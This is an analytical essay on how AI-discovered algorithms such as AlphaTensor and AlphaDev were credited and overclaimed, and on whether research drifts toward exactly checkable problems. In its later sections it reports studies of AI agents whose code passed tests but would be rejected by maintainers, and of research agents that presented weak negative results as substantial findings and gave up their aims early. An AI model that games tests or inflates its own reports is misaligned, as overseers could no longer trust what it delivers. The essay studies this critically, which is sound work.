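Hahn's *AlphaTensor*, an article for the German technology site heise online, gives a fuller account of two independent experts' views. Markus Bläser, a professor of computational complexity at Saarland University, said that the only improvement on Strassen's algorithm was the new bound for 4×4 matrices. He added that the scheme depends on rules of arithmetic that real numbers do not obey. The Decoder reported his first point but not his second. Bläser was more interested in the tuning for specific hardware, which he thought a person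 would find very difficult. He saw no current use for automatic search in the theory of large matrices, where the subproblems are too big.

Holger Hoos, a professor of machine learning at Leiden and Aachen, called the results "easy to overestimate". He put the gain over known methods at just over 4% for matrices of size 8,192 and just over 2% for size 20,480 on a commercially available graphics processor. He thought the team had "only marginally considered" numerical stability and did not expect anyone to use the algorithms directly in applications.

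Hoos also objected that the team gave no results for actual applications, such as computer graphics or scientific simulation. This objection is his most direct support for the third premise. Without such a test, nobody knew how much a user would gain, so any claim about practical benefit went beyond the evidence.

He is less convincing when he draws a comparison with other work on automatic algorithm design, where he said speed-ups by a factor of 2 to 50 were common. Chip makers have tuned matrix multiplication for decades, which probably leaves less room for improvement than in most other programs. Hahn's article also converts this range into "hundreds to tens of thousands of per cent", although a factor of 50 is a gain of 4,900%. In a sceptical article, this looks like a mistake rather than an attempt to promote DeepMind's rivals.

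| Limit on the claim | Fawzi and colleagues, paper | Fawzi and colleagues, announcement | The Decoder | Hahn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 multiplications only modulo 2 | Stated | Stated, not explained | Missing | Stated, from Bläser |
| Gain over Strassen's method | Shown in a figure | Missing | "Relatively small", from Hoos | About 4% and 2%, from Hoos |
| Stability not part of the score | Stated near the end | Named as a future aim | Missing | Stated, from Hoos |

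Some coverage distinguished theory from practice. Communications of the ACM called the discovery a breakthrough but described the results as "more theoretical than practical at this point."

### AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), combines accurate numbers with much larger claims. According to its subtitle, new algorithms "will transform the foundations of computing". But one sentence gives both the 70% gain for short sequences and the 1.7% gain for long ones, so readers can see how much the benefit shrinks.

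VentureBeat's *DeepMind's AlphaDev discovers sorting algorithms that can revolutionize computing foundations* repeats both figures but drops the "up to" from "up to 70%". Axios' *AI speeds computer code building blocks* (2023) opens with the 70% figure for "sorting data", without mentioning in that sentence that it applies to very short sequences. The phrase "70% faster" can also understate the result, because the routine for five elements took about 70% less time, which makes it more than three times as fast.

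Mankowitz and Michi write that saving a single instruction "can have a huge impact" because programs use these algorithms trillions of times a day. On a 3 GHz processor, one simple instruction takes about a third of a nanosecond, so a trillion of them take less than six minutes. The C++ routine saves much more, about 24 nanoseconds per sort of five integers on Skylake, but a trillion such sorts would still save less than seven hours on one core. At ten trillion sorts a day, the worldwide saving would equal about three cores running continuously. This estimate relies on a microbenchmark and could be wrong by a large factor, but the number of calls alone does not show that the impact is huge.

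DeepMind described AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme more carefully in its May 2025 announcement, specifying that it was for complex-valued matrices and noting that AlphaTensor had improved on Strassen's result for 4×4 matrices only in binary arithmetic. It also called Strassen's algorithm the best previously known "in this setting", although Kaporin had announced a similar scheme in 2024. Nothing indicates that DeepMind knew about Kaporin's work, so this looks like a gap in the literature search.

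The words "in this setting" also matter because Shmuel Winograd had shown in the 1960s how to multiply two 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications. His method uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each of the 16 entries of the product needs two bracketed multiplications, for a total of 32. The corrections x₁x₂ depend only on a row of the first matrix and the corrections y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so the program calculates eight of each and reuses them, which brings the total to 48. But the identity requires y₂x₂ = x₂y₂, which is generally false when the entries are matrix blocks, so the method does not work recursively. AlphaEvolve's record is for schemes that work recursively, and it is wrong to call 48 a new low for 4×4 matrices without that qualification.

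Readers made larger claims. In the forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found*, the first poster predicts that the algorithm "will save the industry billions". The next person to reply calls this "Probably an overstatement", and another reader asks whether the algorithm is numerically stable. The prediction may have been a joke, but nothing in the 48-multiplication result supports it.

### Four situations that look alike

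A gap between the score and the credit can arise in at least four ways. Each needs its own evidence.

| Situation | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The team openly declares a proxy | The original text names the score and what it leaves out, where its readers will see it |
| The team honestly mistakes the proxy for the goal | The team relies on the proxy in its own decisions, and corrects itself when it learns of the gap |
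| Readers exaggerate | The original text contains a limit that later accounts drop |
| The team deliberately chooses a flattering metric | Drafts, messages or logs show that the team knew of less favourable measurements and left them out for that reason |

AlphaTensor's treatment of stability is mostly an openly declared proxy. The team published the stability factors of its worst schemes as well as its best, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the problem. One can still criticize it for reporting those numbers only in the supplement.

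The team ran a separate search that scored running time, so it had not confused the number of multiplications with running time. Readers of the announcement could have made that mistake in good faith. Mankowitz and colleagues likewise scored programs by measured latency where program length predicted latency poorly, although measuring it was slower.

The Decoder exaggerated the result by leaving out "modulo 2", a limit that both the paper and the announcement include. This was most likely carelessness. The article's mistake about 5×5 matrices did not make the record look more impressive, which suggests that the writer was summarizing a technical result in a hurry.

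AlphaDev's developers themselves made the promise to transform computing. But they printed the 1.7% figure in the same announcement, so they did not choose a flattering metric and hide the rest. Showing deliberate deception would require evidence such as an internal estimate of the total saving that the writers knew about and left out. Without such evidence, one can say only that they claimed more than their measurements supported.

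### What gaming by a community would look like

In the 1970s the social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. One of his examples was school achievement tests, which stop measuring education well once high scores become the goal of teaching.

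An exact check prevents researchers from faking a 48-multiplication scheme, even if their careers depend on it. But they can still choose which exactly verified scores to pursue and which results to publish.

Machine learning research is a useful comparison because its metrics are easy to count. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) examined 3,867 performance results from an online repository. They concluded that most of the metrics could give an inadequate picture of performance, and that researchers rarely used the better alternatives. For example, if 99 of 100 medical scans are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate but never finds the disease.

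Gaming would involve choosing a metric after seeing the results, to make one's own method look good. If everyone in a field reports accuracy because earlier papers did, that is a bad habit but not yet gaming. Suppose a new method is no better than an old one, and each of ten independent metrics is equally likely to favour either. The new method will win on at least one metric with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. If every team reported only its best metric, nearly every paper would contain a correctly calculated improvement even though the methods were not getting better.

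*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found something closer to this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. Some companies could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the results they liked. By the study's count, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by independent random error, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high. The website's operators disputed parts of the study. Even so, it shows the kind of evidence needed to support a charge of gaming, which is a record of unpublished results.

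The equivalent in matrix multiplication would be a team that measured multiplications, additions, running time and stability for each scheme, then advertised whichever result looked best. AlphaTensor's developers came closest when they singled out their most stable scheme, but they gave the full range in the same passage. They also reported multiplication counts for sizes where AlphaTensor only matched the existing record.

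### Choosing a problem that a search can solve

Defenders of this research can reply that scientists ordinarily choose a tractable, well-defined part of a larger problem. The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble". A chemist who wants a better battery may spend years on one property of one material, and nobody accuses her of gaming for measuring it precisely. If choosing an achievable objective counts as gaming, the term covers most good research and is too broad to be useful.

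This reply is stronger because mathematicians already competed on the multiplication count when DeepMind adopted it, so DeepMind did not invent a score to suit its system. Hoos also pointed out that most earlier research had looked for provable gains on arbitrarily large matrices, and that those gains appear only at "astronomically large" sizes. The AlphaTensor team moved closer to what users want than much of the field had, because it searched for schemes at practical sizes and then timed some of them.

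The reply works well against the second premise. A team can in good faith favour problems it can solve, and doing so does not by itself mislead anyone. Many such choices together could push a whole field in the wrong direction without any team gaming anything, but whether they do is a separate question.

It does not answer the third premise, because a researcher can choose a sensible subproblem and then describe its solution as a solution to the whole. Just as we can ask whether designers would withdraw a score, we can also ask whether people would withdraw credit. Someone who credited the 47-multiplication scheme with faster weather forecasts would take that back after learning that it fails for real numbers, but the record would stand. Because the fault in such a case is in the description, "overclaiming" is a more accurate name than "gaming".

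"Gaming" would be the right word if a team picked a score because it expected people to misread it. For example, a team might advertise a multiplication count knowing that its scheme was slow and that readers would take the count for running time. A critic would have to show what the team knew and intended. The AlphaTensor and AlphaDev publications do not show that, and both teams published the measurements that critics later used against the larger claims.

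## Whether research drifts toward what is cheap to check exactly

The *drift hypothesis* is that problems needing expert judgment gradually get less attention as many teams sensibly pick problems where a program can confirm success. Because this is a claim about where effort goes over time, one team's choice of an easily checked problem is not enough to support it.

The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. When an exact check takes little computation, a search can try millions of candidates, and a larger search usually finds more. The results attract publicity, funding and new researchers, who then work on similar problems.

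An invented example shows how quickly research could drift toward checkable problems. Suppose these problems get 20% of a field's effort and yield 1.5 times as many results per hour as other problems, and researchers divide each year's effort in proportion to the previous year's results. The checkable share rises to 27% after one year and 65% after five. If the easy checkable problems run out and both kinds of work become equally productive, the share stops rising.

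Work on the other problems doesn't necessarily shrink. Its share of total effort falls from 80% to 35% over five years, but if total effort grows by a factor of 2.3 in that time, it still gets as many hours as before. A fall in hours would therefore be stronger evidence of harm than a fall in share.

### What data would settle it

Counting published results would be misleading, because under this mechanism checkable problems yield more results per hour. In the example, these problems supply 27% of the results even before anyone changes what they work on.

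A proper test needs figures for working hours, grants, doctoral topics and computing time in the same fields, from several years before checking became easy to several years after. Researchers would also have to classify the problems by how people check solutions, ideally before looking at the trend. The hypothesis would gain support if effort moved toward checkable problems faster than before, and lose support if their share of effort stayed steady. If checkable problems gained only from new money and new computers, their share would have risen without taking anything from other work.

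A narrower comparison is possible with libraries of formal statements. Open problems are added to Google DeepMind's library at different dates, so one could compare how much attention each problem gets before and after its formal statement appears. But the maintainers may pick problems that are already becoming popular, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of formalizing them.

Studies of individual systems mostly record which problems people chose and how well the systems did. They can provide evidence for parts of the mechanism, but they can't establish a trend.

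### AlphaEvolve's 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* applies AlphaEvolve to 67 problems from the mathematical literature, some solved and some unsolved. The team could restate most of them as a search for upper or lower bounds on a number. AlphaEvolve looks for examples, and an example often proves a bound in only one direction.

One of the problems concerns non-negative functions f. For each t, the integral ∫ f(t − x)f(x) dx adds up the products of f at pairs of points whose sum is t. The problem asks for the largest constant C such that the maximum of this integral, for t between −1/2 and 1/2, is always at least C times the square of the area under f between −1/4 and 1/4. Any single function gives an upper limit on C, which is the ratio of that maximum to the squared area. Proving a lower limit requires an argument that covers every function.

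The set of all such functions is infinite-dimensional, meaning that no fixed number of coordinates can describe every function in it. The search therefore uses step functions. For n steps of equal width with heights a₁, …, aₙ, the ratio is

2n·M/(a₁ + … + aₙ)²,

where M is the largest total of the products aᵢaⱼ over all pairs (i, j) with the same i + j. A single step gives a ratio of 2. Two steps with heights 2 and 1 have M = 4, so the ratio is 4·4/9, or about 1.778. Ten steps are enough to beat π/2, about 1.571, which at one point was the conjectured answer. The formula involves no numerical integration, so a program can evaluate it exactly for fractional heights.

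Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians knew that C was between 1.28 and 1.50992. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound to 1.5032, which closed about 3% of the gap, and left the lower bound unchanged. Computers can help with lower bounds on this problem too, so the one-sided result partly reflects the choice of task.

The team also adjusted scores to suit the search. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other, the team used a score based on the distances between cylinders instead of the obvious one, the number of touching cylinders. A score that changes gradually lets the search detect when it is getting closer.

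By Quanta Magazine's count in April 2026, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. The improvements were small, and AlphaEvolve could at best match any result that was already optimal.

These results took little time or money. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and on the problem about C, runs with a small language model beat the previous bound for a few dollars. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four mathematicians involved, told Quanta that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his team needed a day or two. This supports the first half of the feedback loop, in which easy checking produces more results per hour.

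The success rate is weak evidence about mathematics in general, since the team picked problems that it could turn into scores. Terence Tao, another of the four, described AI's record in mathematics as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", though his own team published its failures.

The team also proposes using systems like AlphaEvolve to sort large collections of problems. Problems these systems fail to solve would be labeled "AlphaEvolve-hard", and researchers could focus on the more promising ones. That would make the feedback loop a deliberate policy, because success with one method would guide what people work on next.

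But the label "AlphaEvolve-hard" could also have the opposite effect. The team found that AlphaEvolve is good at combining standard ideas and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. A mathematician looking for new ideas might therefore seek out problems with that label, while a funder who wanted quick results would avoid them.

### Training on answers that a program can mark

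How easily work can be checked also affects what AI models are good at. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model attempts a problem several times and a program marks each attempt. The program may compare the final answer with a known one, run tests on code, or check a proof with Lean. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like the attempts that passed.

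In one common version, a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and training weights each attempt by its score minus the average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of +0.75 and each fail −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore improves mainly on problems that a program can grade and that the model already solves some of the time.

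A clear proof and an unreadable one get the same score if both pass. A program that compares only final answers will give full marks even to a solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

METR, which measures what AI agents can do, expects such training to favour tasks that programs can grade. Its *Research Update* (2025) adds that the gap may close if language models turn out to judge well enough to provide rewards for less clear-cut work. The experiment with GPT-4o-mini showed that a weak judge would not be enough.

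If the gap persists, researchers will have another reason to choose checkable problems, because their AI tools will be most useful there.

### Passing tests and satisfying experts

Programming is a good place to measure this gap, because programmers use both automatic tests and human reviewers. Software tests run the code on a limited set of inputs, so they are not exact checks. A function that should return the absolute value of x passes tests at −1, 0 and 1 even if it returns x².

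In a 2025 study, METR gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the projects' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. One of the four had a fault in its main function that the projects' tests had missed, and all four included too few new tests. By METR's rough estimate, a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The original tasks had taken their human authors an average of 1.3 hours.

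In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models. Maintainers decide what goes into a project, and these four were not told who or what had written the changes. The changes were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues with automatic tests.

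The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates were 24 percentage points lower than their test pass rates. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

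Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests missed these errors. Others worked but were badly written, and tests of a program's output don't measure how well the code is written, even if they cover every input.

If training on checkable rewards were making the two standards diverge, the gap between them should grow with newer models. METR estimated that it grew by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. For only the models that were the best available at their release, the estimate was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so the evidence for a widening gap is weak.

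METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better.

Research is harder to test than code. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

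The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent.

Lack of feedback doesn't fully explain this. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made and never recommended accepting a draft, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Training that rewards passing a fixed test may not teach a model when to abandon its approach, but the experiment wasn't designed to find the cause.

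The authors knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Two papers are also a very small sample. A repeat on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

Kirgis and colleagues also list 15 earlier tests and demonstrations of AI systems doing AI research. In 12 of them a program or a language model scored the work, and in three people reviewed it. The list is a selection by researchers who argue for more human review, so the true proportion may differ. Still, it suggests that the study of AI research also concentrates on what is easy to score. This is understandable, since automatic scoring is quick and repeatable, while an expert took days to review each of these two papers.

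### Machine mathematics in autumn 2026

The range of problems that AI systems could work on grew quickly in 2026. AlphaEvolve needs a score that can improve gradually, but a model that writes proofs needs only a precise statement to prove, and the proof can be checked once it is finished.

Some benchmark designers now choose problems for their importance and formalize them afterwards. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and turned out to be fairly easy, while others became central to whole fields. Bloom chose the benchmark's 68 problems from the 652 still open in August, based on their significance and difficulty. In the first official run, with a limit of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Further attempts raised Astra's count to five and the total cost to more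 than $220,000.

By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to the benchmark's website, which Adamczewski and Bloom's project updates by hand. Many of those solutions came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

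The release covers topics including number theory, algebraic geometry, graph colouring and the new bound on matrix multiplication. This breadth counts against the idea that machine mathematics will stay confined to counting problems and numerical records. But somebody had already stated all of these problems precisely, and a model that answers 4,000 given questions isn't choosing which new definition would be worth studying.

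OpenAI also published many results without an exact check. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, only about 300 had formal proofs, and validating the rest could take mathematicians years. thezvi (2026) notes in the newsletter post *New Math from OpenAI* that the first three manuscripts to be withdrawn all lacked formal proofs. So OpenAI produced and published these papers even though they were slow to check, and left much of the checking to other people.

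A formal proof can also take a lot of work. Another OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, was 18 pages long. The Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain. If there is a drift toward exact checking, it may therefore favour fields that the library already covers well.

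Correct proofs can still be hard to use. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This is one anecdote about a very large release, but a check that tests only a proof's validity does not reward a model for explaining the proof well.

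Fame also affects where AI companies spend their money. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it aimed its model at the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems with million-dollar prizes, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. It then spent millions of dollars on computing. Experts can take months to check a proof, so rivalry explains this choice better than ease of checking does.

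There is also direct demand for checkers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project includes open problems designed so that a custom program can check any proposed solution. Anyone can buy access to those programs, but so far only OpenAI has. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) notes that results differ in significance, so the project also asks mathematicians to judge how much each problem matters.

### Effort that might not have gone elsewhere

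Much of this work may add to research without displacing other research. Tao described searching long lists for easy problems as "tedious and thankless and not something humans want to do". If nobody was going to work on a neglected Erdős problem, using a model to solve it overnight doesn't divert anyone from a better question. The computing power might have had other uses, but probably not in mathematics that is hard to check.

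AI systems can also help where no exact check exists. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to prove that a method Yurii Nesterov proposed in 1983 for finding the minimum of a function converges. The model kept giving him incorrect proofs. Ryu checked each one himself, kept the useful steps and gave them back to the model. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

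AI companies have also tried problems whose solutions are hard to check. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes them as problems where correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

Formalization may reduce the difference between checkable and uncheckable problems. After someone has formalized a deep theorem and added it to the library, later proofs can cite it in one line. Tao told Quanta that it now seems possible to formalize a significant fraction of mathematics with AI. If most theorems become easy to check, researchers will no longer have an incentive to favour particular fields for that reason. They will still have an incentive to prove stated theorems rather than look for good questions, and they could still formalize the wrong statement.

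The argument that effort is only being added, not diverted from other work, holds better for computers than for people. Gómez-Serrano estimates that he now spends about two-thirds of his time using AI. Some mathematicians have left universities for AI companies, and Ryu took leave to join OpenAI. These examples show people shifting their time and jobs toward AI, but they don't show people choosing problems because they are easy to check.

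People could even move away from problems that are easy to check exactly. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University thinks OpenAI's release wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. Those who start again may avoid precisely stated open problems, because a model could solve one before they do. Computing effort would then concentrate on checkable problems while people worked more on definitions, explanations and new theories. Figures that combined human and computing effort would not show this split.

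### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a further risk, that people's goals may change along with their choice of problems. In what he calls *value capture*, a person whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and gradually starts basing decisions on that version instead. For example, someone might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring about the steps themselves, even on days when resting would be better.

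Goodhart's law describes a score that stops tracking a goal. In value capture, the goal changes to match the score, so the person no longer sees a gap between them. Value capture would therefore undermine the test of whether designers would withdraw a score after seeing how a result earned it. A mathematician who once wanted to understand a subject but now mainly wants to settle listed problems would see no reason to withdraw credit from an unreadable proof.

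Nguyen attributes the appeal of such numbers partly to how easily people in different settings can understand them. An institution can compare people in different places only if its measure leaves out most of the local detail. A funder, a journalist and a dean understand "problems solved" in roughly the same way, but it takes an expert to judge whether work "made the subject clearer".

One objection is that people can pursue a number without letting it replace their other values. Nguyen's own work on games describes players who care intensely about winning for an evening and then stop. Researchers in matrix multiplication seem to do something similar, competing on the number of multiplications but measuring accuracy or speed when they want those. A shared exact score can also serve people's wider values, because it lets an unknown person's proof count for as much as a famous professor's.

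One weakness of the comparison with games is that players can set the score aside when the game ends, while researchers are still scored as their careers continue. A doctoral student who needs a job is less free to ignore the scores than a professor with a permanent post. The objection therefore depends on how universities and funders use the scores, as well as on how individual researchers think about them.

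Many mathematicians clearly still hold wider values. After OpenAI announced its solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Akshay Venkatesh, also a Fields medalist, told Quanta that there are infinitely many ways to formulate any piece of mathematics, and that human values guide the choice.

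These are among the most established people in the field, and they formed their values before the new systems existed. If value capture is happening, it would probably appear first among people just starting out. A better way to detect it would be to ask each year's new doctoral students how they chose their problems and what they would count as success.
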